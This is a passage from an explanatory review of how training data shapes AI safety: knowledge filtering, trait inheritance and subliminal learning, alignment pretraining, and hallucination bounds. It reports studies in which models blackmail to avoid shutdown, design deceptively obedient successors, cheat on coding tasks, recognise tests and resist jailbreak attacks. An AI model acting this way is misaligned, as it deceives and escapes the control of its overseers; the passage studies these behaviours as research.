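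Guessing cannot explain the 30.6% in the first row. On average, about 13 of the 10,000 drugs cause any given outcome on their own, so a random guess would be right about once in 750 attempts. The model had evidently learned the forbidden direction from permitted text. It got the facts from statements about side effects, and it learned how to get from an outcome back to a drug from statements about safe outcomes.

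Rewriting did worse than filtering, probably because a warning that links a drug to a dangerous outcome still teaches the link.

Removing every unsafe outcome solved the problem but lowered accuracy on permitted questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. Some of these questions are about side effects, which a model with no data on unsafe outcomes cannot answer. If side effects made up a third of the questions and the model did worse only on those, its accuracy would fall to about 49%, so this loss alone could explain the drop. Filtering cannot avoid this problem because the rule allows one use of a fact and forbids another, while a filter can only keep or remove the fact.

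The percentages are a poor guide to results from a real corpus. The researchers expressed each link between a single drug and an outcome in 1,400 different wordings, whereas a real corpus may mention a rare side effect only a few times. A model trained on it would learn such facts less well, which would make them harder to reverse.

### Facts scattered over many documents

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models could make a larger inference than reversing a sentence by combining evidence from thousands of documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements about where a city identified only as "City 50337" lay in relation to known cities, such as its distance from Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from it.

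A model was trained on about 5,000 statements about City 50337, which gave its distances from other places. No document said that the city was Paris. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, and three circles are usually enough to fix a single point. After training, the model could often identify the city and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

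A filter that checks each document for the forbidden fact would have found nothing to remove. Deleting any single statement would have made almost no difference, because the rest still implied Paris.

The ability was unreliable. In another task, the model had to infer mathematical functions from pairs of inputs and outputs, and it never learned some of them. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. Both models are now far behind the best, so current models can probably combine more evidence. However, these experiments supplied thousands of examples about one fact, and a pretraining corpus may contain much less evidence for a filtered fact.

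These results help explain why filtering worked well in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed most of the evidence along with the dangerous facts. The simple filter in MedSafetyWorld still left every fact in the corpus in another form. A knowledge filter has to remove both statements of a fact and the evidence for it, and a more capable model can use more kinds of text as evidence.

### Safety Reflection Pretraining

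The last row of the MedSafetyWorld table shows the results of Safety Reflection Pretraining, the method that *Beyond Safe Data* proposes. It kept accuracy on permitted questions at 75%. The method adds labels to the training text in three steps:

1. A program splits each document into segments of up to about 100 words, without breaking sentences where possible.
2. A small classifier judges each segment, and the program inserts "Safe" or "Unsafe" after it, with the type of harm if there is one.
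3. After an "Unsafe" judgement, the program also inserts the marker that ends a text, so that the model learns to stop writing there.

The model therefore learns to stop when it judges what it has just written to be bad, without the search procedure that SafeLM relies on.

The researchers tested the method on ordinary text by training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared models that had the judgements added during pretraining, post-training, both or neither. The table shows how often the resulting assistants complied with harmful requests under two kinds of attack. AdvBench and DirectHarm4 are sets of such requests.

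| Judgements added in | Stronger attack | Weaker attack, AdvBench | Weaker attack, DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 22.4% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Adding judgements only to the pretraining data made the base model complete harmful text less often, in 2.9% of cases compared with 9.9% without them. It did not help the finished assistant, apparently because ordinary post-training, whose examples contain no judgements, taught the model to leave them out. Most of the benefit came from adding judgements to the post-training data. Adding them to the pretraining data as well roughly halved the remaining failures under the stronger attack.

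Pretraining with judgements also made models better at recognising harm. They identified 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for models that saw judgements only in post-training, but their precision was lower, at 95% compared with 98%. The gap in recognition narrowed in larger models, so a large developer might gain less from labelling its whole corpus.

The method does not stop a model from inferring harmful answers, so it protects only as long as the model keeps judging them. A company that controls fine-tuning can preserve this behaviour by adding a few of its own examples to each customer's data and prompting the model to judge its answers when it runs. These measures reduced compliance with harmful requests from about 21% to 0% after harmless fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 7% after harmful fine-tuning. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot enforce either measure.

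### Traits inherited from the model that wrote the data

Developers often train a new assistant on replies written by an existing one, called the teacher. Google DeepMind found that versions of Gemini that had only gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished products on safety tests. Removing bad replies from the fine-tuning data therefore seemed a natural way to get rid of unwanted traits.

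It often worked surprisingly badly, according to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal report from June 2026 (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). The team studied three traits:

- **Date confusion.** Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026 when summarising a document from that year.
- **Blackmail.** Gemini blackmails someone in a highly contrived test scenario.
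- **Negative emotion.** Gemini expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

To find where the traits came from, the team took 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show these traits. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts several times, using replies from a different source each time. The model trained on replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro showed date confusion and blackmail. Both traits largely disappeared in the model trained on the original replies in Olmo's data, which other models had written. Since the prompts were the same, the replies must have caused most of the difference.

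The team then looked for the replies responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's reply or Olmo's mentioned a date. The researchers tried both replacing Gemini's replies to these prompts and dropping the prompts altogether:

| Replies to prompts involving dates | Replies to all other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

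They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play. They suspect that Gemini blackmails in the test because it tends to play along with a scenario, and that the new model inherits this tendency.

Dropping the prompts failed because it left the model with no examples of how to handle dates, so the model extended what it had learned from Gemini's other replies. Adding Olmo's replies worked because they gave it examples of better behaviour. For the same reason, filtering every hostile opening out of a corpus doesn't determine how a model will respond to hostility.

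By contrast, negative emotion fell when the team changed the prompts, while the choice of teacher made little difference. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new teacher will remove every trait.

The team does not know exactly how the traits get past a filter. The classifier may miss mild examples that together have a noticeable effect. The new model may also generalize from many small signs to the kind of assistant that would write such replies, then adopt the rest of that character. Or the traits might pass through text unrelated to them.

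### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated the last possibility in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
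3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student is a copy of the same original model, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

After training only on lists of numbers, the student chooses cats much more often than before. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues had other models examine the lists, but none could identify the trait. Hughes (2026) reported in the Live Science article *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that models can also pass on violent tendencies through data that never refers to violence.

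A filter for violence would keep all of these lists, however strict it was, because no individual list is at all violent.

### Why imitating numbers can transfer a taste for cats

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the effect, assuming that teacher and student start from the same weights and that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For a given input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ.

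Suppose the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference. Its weights change by

η JᵀJΔ,

where η is proportional to the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, we take the inner product with Δ:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖².

Because a squared length is never negative, the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher whenever Δ changes the outputs on this input. The input can be about anything. If Δ came from a small step of training to express a love of cats, the student's step also makes it slightly more likely to express that love.

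A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Suppose its liking for cats is a, its output on number lists is a + b, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like cats raises a to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and is trained only on the teacher's number output. Gradient descent raises the student's two weights equally until they add up to 1, so each ends at 0.5. The student now matches the teacher's number output and has half the teacher's liking for cats.

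If the student's number output were b − a instead, the same training would end with a = −0.5 and b = 0.5. This student would also match the teacher's numbers, but its preference for cats would fall. Two networks that start from different random weights can differ in this way, which is why the theorem requires a shared starting point.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues confirmed the effect in small image classifiers. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits and gave it extra outputs that played no part in classifying them. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to reproduce only those extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit or a label during training, but it could recognise digits much better than chance.

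The theorem covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee the same direction over a long training run, once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured the direction of the student's steps throughout training in the digit experiment and found that they continued to point weakly towards the teacher's trait.

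In language models, the transfer seems to depend partly on accidental connections inside the network. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights, then used the noisy version as both teacher and student. This made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times in another. If a meaningful association had carried the trait, such as the one between cats and nine lives, the noise should have weakened it.

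*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the teacher's activations. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. A developer who already knows which trait to worry about might therefore be able to suppress it in the teacher, even though nobody can filter it out of the text.

### Whether teacher and student must share a starting point

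The theorem shows that a shared starting point is enough for transfer under its assumptions, but it does not show that one is necessary. In their experiments, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different weights, which suggested that a shared starting point was necessary.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small base models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They trained many students on number lists from teachers that favoured a particular animal, and control students on lists from teachers with no such preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students.

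| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

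Transfer therefore doesn't require the teacher and student to share a starting point, although it is much stronger when they are the same model. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long fine-tuning, which also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

Google DeepMind counted its findings as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. Given these results, different starting weights no longer rule it out. But subliminal learning is still not the most likely explanation for date confusion, because the trait depended heavily on replies that mentioned dates.

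Researchers also disagree about whether the effect needs a particular kind of fine-tuning. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model, but Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. The disagreement matters for pretraining, which always changes all the weights.

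Nief and colleagues also found that the effect was fragile. In one test, "wolf" appeared in about 50% of a student model's answers when its opening instructions matched those used in fine-tuning. Without opening instructions, the rate was 13%, close to the original model's 9%.

### What this means for pretraining data

In MedSafetyWorld and in the experiments with teachers, the unwanted property belongs to the texts as a group and can't be found in any single one, just as letters of recommendation can be biased only as a group. A developer could list MedSafetyWorld's links between drugs and unsafe outcomes, but nobody knows in advance what to count in the teachers' number lists.

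Choosing what to leave out of training can itself give a model a trait. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used lists of truly random numbers, with no teacher model. They calculated which numbers would make a model more or less likely to favour a chosen animal, then skipped the training penalty on some of them. This changed which animal the model named as its favourite. A filter designed to remove virology is unlikely to shift a model so consistently in one direction by accident, but if it did, checking the remaining text would not reveal it.

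*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related method that takes existing examples of preferred and rejected replies and selects those that best agree with a model instructed to have some trait. Every selected example could pass a content filter, because the trait comes from the selection.

None of these experiments pretrained a model on a normal corpus with some model-written text mixed in, so it is uncertain how strongly traits spread this way during pretraining. The effect is probably weaker than in fine-tuning, because a new model starts from random weights and so does not share a starting point with the models that wrote its training data. The model-written text also usually comes from several models, and it is mixed with human writing.

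Dilution is not a complete safeguard, though. In Google DeepMind's experiments, date confusion rose smoothly as the team replaced randomly chosen Olmo replies with Gemini's, which suggests that a small share of Gemini text would have a small effect. But blackmail increased when the team used Gemini's replies for only 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all from a safety dataset and involving refusals.

Midtraining may carry more risk than early pretraining. Developers use much more model-written text then, such as the rewritten passages in Beam's midtraining data. Tang and colleagues used versions of Pythia models from different points in pretraining as both teachers and students. Preferences passed through number lists only weakly with early versions, but much more strongly with later ones. If a developer post-trains an early version of a model and uses it to write midtraining data for the same model,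 the teacher and student also share a starting point, which satisfies the theorem's main condition.

The risk is probably greatest in post-training, where a single teacher model may generate most of the examples. Some developers also have the student generate text and train it to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that this method transferred preferences more consistently than number lists did, and with less training. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, including tokens that never appear in the text, so filtering the text cannot remove all of the signal.

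In ordinary model-written text, visible habits are probably a bigger problem than hidden signals in numbers. A teacher model that tends to play along with any scenario will do so in thousands of acceptable replies, and a new model can learn the tendency from them. Testing the teacher for unwanted traits before using its text is easier than finding traces of them afterwards. If a trait still gets through, Google DeepMind's results suggest replacing the relevant replies with those of a better-behaved model instead of deleting them. Models can inherit good traits too, so a developer can use a well-behaved model's replies to train the next one.

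## Acting well as an AI assistant: the effect of what the training text says about AI

A model can pick up traits from another model's replies, and perhaps also from what people write about AI. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text to suit the speaker. Developers usually tell the finished model that it is an AI assistant, so it may answer as the AI systems in its training text would. Many of those systems come from science fiction, where they often deceive people or resist being switched off.

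### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Researchers call a model misaligned if it acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, warned that training text predicting that powerful AI will have bad goals could make models more likely to adopt such goals. *Alignment Pretraining* takes its name for this effect, self-fulfilling misalignment, from Turner. It also credits essays by the pseudonymous writers Janus (2022) and nostalgebraist (2025) as major influences.

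Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner calling the effect still "pretty hypothetical". The AI Futures Project, in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that one more story has little influence among the thousands that already exist about good and bad AIs. If the effect turned out to matter, developers could clean their data. This is a good reason for people to keep writing about the risks of AI, but a developer can add or remove millions of documents at once, which could have a much larger effect than one story.

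### Four corpora and 4,174 dilemmas

To measure the effect, the *Alignment Pretraining* team at Geodesic Research trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. They compared four corpora:

- **Unfiltered.** This was ordinary web text followed by standard midtraining data. The team reused the unfiltered pretrained model from *Deep Ignorance* and gave it new midtraining.
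- **Filtered.** The team removed most text about AI and replaced it with repeats of other documents.
- **Bad examples added.** The unfiltered corpus gained synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave, which made up about 1% of the tokens.
- **Good examples added.** The same share of synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving well.

The filter used a word list to remove any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that combined a word like "robot" with a negative one like "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including harmless ones such as a news report on military ethics that mentioned a robot for finding land mines.

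The test had 4,174 dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can give the new model the goals its developers specified, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals but seemingly obedient to evaluators. The misaligned options are tempting because they would help a system with almost any goal, for instance by giving it more resources or keeping it from being shut down.

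Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the dilemmas, basing 2,671 on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 on a textbook. For each dilemma in the first group, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which the AI made a good choice and about as many in which it made a bad one. The documents included research papers, news articles and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The team wrote no documents for the textbook dilemmas, so that it could use them to test whether the effect carried over to new situations.

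### Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The team tested the models before and after post-training, which was the same for every model: about 2 million example conversations, then preference training. The results after post-training are for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Corpus | Article dilemmas, base model | Textbook dilemmas, base model | Article dilemmas, post-trained | Textbook dilemmas, post-trained |
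|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

The effect of data curation alone depends on whether it includes adding text as well as removing it. Removing text lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, while adding good examples without removing anything lowered it to 9%. The difference between the two methods was even clearer after post-training, when the filtered model was only six percentage points better than the unfiltered one. Doing both brought little further benefit, with a misaligned choice rate of 4.2% before post-training and 7.3% after it.

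As with hostile prompts, filtering leaves the model with few examples of how to respond, while the added documents show the right choice and the reasons for it.

*Alignment Pretraining* suggests that it might still be worth filtering out detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use them to work out when it is being watched. But removing all discussion of AI would probably make a model much less useful to people who study AI safety.

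The bad examples had a smaller effect than the good ones. The base model trained on bad examples throughout did no worse than random guessing, which would give a rate of 50%. After post-training, it behaved better than the unfiltered model. Bad examples in pretraining may have made bad behaviour easier to train away, as they did in the experiments with 4chan text.

### Adding the documents late

The team also tried adding the documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training afterwards. The table shows misaligned choices on the article dilemmas. The models received the same instruction after post-training as before it.

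| When the documents were added | Synthetic tokens | Good examples, base | Good examples, post-trained | Bad examples, base | Bad examples, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 9.3% | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 13.8% | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 9.4% | 73.5% | 42.6% |

Documents added late in training changed the base models most. After post-training, good examples added at the very end worked about as well as eleven times as many examples spread throughout training. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the late version did slightly worse (15.2% compared with 13.2%). A developer can therefore test and improve such documents without repeating all of pretraining.

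The late bad examples are also the best evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment. Base models trained on them chose the misaligned option well above chance, and the finished assistants still chose it 42% to 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

### How much the dilemmas can show

The synthetic documents came from the same scenarios as nearly two thirds of the questions, which could have made the test too easy. The models improved by a similar amount on the textbook dilemmas, which shows that they did not simply memorise answers. But one model wrote both sets of dilemmas in the same format and on similar themes, so while this is evidence that the effect extends to new dilemmas, it doesn't show whether the effect extends to other kinds of test.

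Similarity to the test does seem to matter. The team also tried adding fiction, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion. These stories helped much less than documents about the types of dilemma in the test. The team suggests that many of the tokens in fiction are scenery and plot, and that a small model may not generalise well from everyday situations to high-stakes ones.

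Each question is also a single choice between two written options. A model can learn that an AI is supposed to choose the honest option and still not behave honestly during a long task where nobody points out the dilemma. The models in this experiment were too weak for more realistic tests.

The team trained only one model per condition, at about $35,000 each. A difference of 36 points is very unlikely to come from chance variation in training, but some of the smaller differences could. Average scores on seven benchmarks of general ability fell from 49% to between 45% and 47% when the team added good examples to the unfiltered corpus. On the test of everyday physical reasoning, adding them throughout training lowered the score from 66% to 55%, but adding them to the filtered corpus left it at 66%. Some of the loss in general ability may therefore also be due to chance.

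Better post-training might also reduce the need for the documents. OLMo-2 7B, an open model of similar size that the team did not alter, chose the misaligned option in only 7.7% of the article dilemmas and 3.7% of the textbook ones when given the same instruction. It did better than the post-trained model with good examples throughout. The safety examples in the team's own post-training mostly concerned toxicity and requests for dangerous help, not deception or seeking power, which left more room for the documents to help.

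### Emergent misalignment

The documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment (Betley et al., 2025), in which bad behaviour spreads beyond a narrow fine-tuning task.

*Alignment Pretraining* fine-tuned models from all four conditions on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. It then asked them open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense.

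All four models became misaligned on all three datasets, and no corpus was consistently better than the others. One model, which had trained on good examples of AI behaviour and then on risky financial advice, recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Ordinary further training did much less damage. The models' rates of misaligned choices hardly changed after more than 700 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code.

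In a follow-up, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to prepare a model for harmful fine-tuning in advance. They extended inoculation prompting, the labelling of bad fine-tuning examples, by teaching the model the label's meaning beforehand:

1. They added a new token to the vocabulary and trained a base model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. The documents explained that AI systems may misbehave in a special research setting marked by this token but behave well everywhere else.
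2. After teaching the model to hold conversations, they fine-tuned it on harmful advice, with an instruction placing it in the special setting.
3. They tested the model without the token.

In a 120-billion-parameter model, the documents reduced harmful advice from 49% to 21% and misalignment on other tests from 41% to 17%. The model still learned harmless habits from the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German. But the method did not work reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling the fine-tuning instruction could bring back some of the bad behaviour. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special midtraining, did at least as well overall.

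### OpenAI's test with reasoning training and agents

Developers now train their models much more heavily after pretraining than the *Alignment Pretraining* team did. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI therefore tried the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, its small reasoning model from 2025. One version trained on 340 million tokens of good examples, another on the same amount of bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

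On the original dilemmas, the version with good examples still did best and the one with bad examples worst, but the differences were smaller. On more varied chat tests, these two versions mostly scored about the same, and both matched or beat the version with neither. In one test of concern for human well-being, the bad examples helped more than the good ones.

OpenAI also tested the models as agents, which use tools and act over several steps. Some tasks gave them a chance to break rules secretly, and others were coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. The good examples helped on a few of these tests and hurt on another. On average, the three versions did not differ significantly.

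The benefit from bad examples is hard to explain if models simply copy the AI characters they read about. OpenAI suggests instead that any text about alignment may make failures more noticeable to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently during reinforcement learning. The documents might also make a model better at recognising tests, which would raise its scores without improving its behaviour in ordinary use.

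OpenAI has also tried teaching good character directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits. They report that the model improved on dozens of benchmarks, and that the improvements extended beyond the subjects used in training and lasted under adversarial pressure.

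### Documents about a model's own character

The documents OpenAI tested describe various AI systems in particular dilemmas. A developer can instead write documents about the character it wants its own model to have. These still count as data curation in the wide sense if the model trains on them before post-training.

Anthropic does this with its constitution, a long description of how its Claude models should think and behave. It started looking for better methods after finding that Claude 4 models, in a fictional test scenario, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) concludes that the main cause was that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. In an unfamiliar agentic situation, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining.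 In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Anthropic trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, then on a small set of general conversations. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many showed an AI handling an awkward conversation well, with narration about its reasoning and state of mind. These stories helped where Geodesic's fiction had largely failed, perhaps because they described the character's decisions in more detail or because the models were more capable.

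The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, unlike most of the effects in OpenAI's experiment. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in mathematics and coding. The documents' effects may therefore last better when later training rewards similar behaviour.

Well-chosen conversations also had a large effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. This reduced misbehaviour across three agentic tests from 22% to about 1%. When they didn't rewrite the advice to fit the constitution better, the rate fell only to 19%. This is post-training rather than data curation, and the figures aren't directly comparable with those for the documents because the starting models and tests differed.

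Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the company's agentic misalignment tests, though other changes to its safety training also contributed to that result. Kutasov and colleagues caution that the methods do not replace good reinforcement learning and would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also found that models sometimes answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

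### Documents as a guide to later examples

Documents about character may work mainly by affecting what a model learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this effect with two copies of the same base model. The first copy trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. Both then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

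Another experiment applied the same approach to agentic misalignment. The models were trained first on documents that discussed principles about self-preservation, including why fear of being replaced can distort judgment, and then on simple conversations that followed these principles. In the tests, each model worked as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced.

Training on both the documents and the conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model from Alibaba's Qwen family and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither alone came close to this. Training only on conversations that also showed the model's reasoning worked better, but still left rates of 48% and 14%. With much more of this reasoning data, however, the second model did almost as well without the documents, so a developer with plenty of good post-training data may gain little from adding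 the documents.

Explaining the reasons for rules also helped. When documents gave only five rules, one model misused its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding explanations reduced this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of about the same total length reduced it to 12%.

### When later examples conflict with the documents

A harder test is whether the intended character persists after post-training on data that contains mistakes. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that requires work to be shared fairly and doesn't mention cost. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter.

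The team next trained the model on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. In tests where the approaches disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the training examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

This is less surprising than it seems from the token counts, because the other 8,028 examples fit both approaches. Only the 164 showed which approach the developer supposedly wanted. But real post-training data can also contain a few examples that reward the wrong behaviour, and the developer may not know about them.

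The documents were also a weak way to teach rules that later examples did not demonstrate. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples covering five of the charter's seven rules. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains were even smaller when the documents described these rules without worked examples.

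Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In another model trained without written reasoning, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. Models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

Most of these results come from single training runs in an invented setting, and developers may have better methods than the published ones. The results still show why developers should test a model's actions as well as its statements about itself. The model that had switched to the cheapest crews retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before.

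## True answers, no copying and guaranteed formats

A developer could train a model only on true statements, delete every passage it must not reproduce, and include only valid examples of a data format. The model would still state some falsehoods, reproduce some of the deleted passages, and occasionally break the format, each for a different reason.

### Why a model trained on the truth invents facts

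Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for lead author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Some hallucinations repeat errors in the training text, and a developer can reduce these by cleaning the text. However, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a base model that predicts text well must also invent facts, even if its training text contains no errors.

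The argument applies to arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from anything else. For example, a model can learn a person's birthday only from a text that states it. The argument does not apply to arithmetic, because a model that has learned the rules can compare two numbers it has never seen together.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and in 20 million of them, the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the corpus, perhaps because it was only given in an obituary. If we take out a random statement and treat it as new, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the corpus lacks that person's birthday. About 20% of new statements from the same sources should therefore also give birthdays that the corpus lacks. This is called the Good–Turing estimate.

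A base model learns to write each kind of statement about as often as that kind appears in its training data. About 200 of every 1,000 birthdays it writes should therefore be for people whose birthdays were not in that data. It can only guess among 365 dates for each of these, so nearly all 200 will be wrong.

The model may accurately recall birthdays that appear only once in its training data. The number of such birthdays matters only because it indicates how many birthdays never appear there.

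A model could avoid these mistakes by writing only birthdays it had seen, but it would then give zero probability to every true statement about someone new. The pretraining penalty for such a statement would be infinite, so pretraining pushes a model to give some probability to every plausible birthday.

### The bound for calibrated models

Kalai and Vempala's bound depends on how well calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it makes with a given probability are, on average, equally common in the kind of text it is learning to predict. With a probability of at least 99%,

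hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n.

Here n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. F is the number of true facts, and H is the number of possible falsehoods of the same kind.

This version is useful only when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, as they do for statements about who ate what, where and why. A birthday has only 364 possible wrong dates, so the third term is 300/364, or about 0.82, and the bound is uninformative.

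Kalai and colleagues later proved a bound that does work for birthdays. It also covers models that respond to questions and may answer "I don't know". For N training examples, and questions with at least E possible wrong answers each, it is

error rate ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

S is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, not counting "I don't know", divided by N. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. In the corpus above, S is 0.2, E is 364 and N is 100 million. The second and third terms come to about 0.005 and 0.015, so a well-calibrated model gives a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% in this case, so the bound is nearly exact.

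The proof uses the language model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. If valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, the classifier makes mistakes, and a calibrated model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice the classifier's.

This argument extends beyond arbitrary facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that the word "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, better data did not correct the mistake.

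### Assumptions and objections

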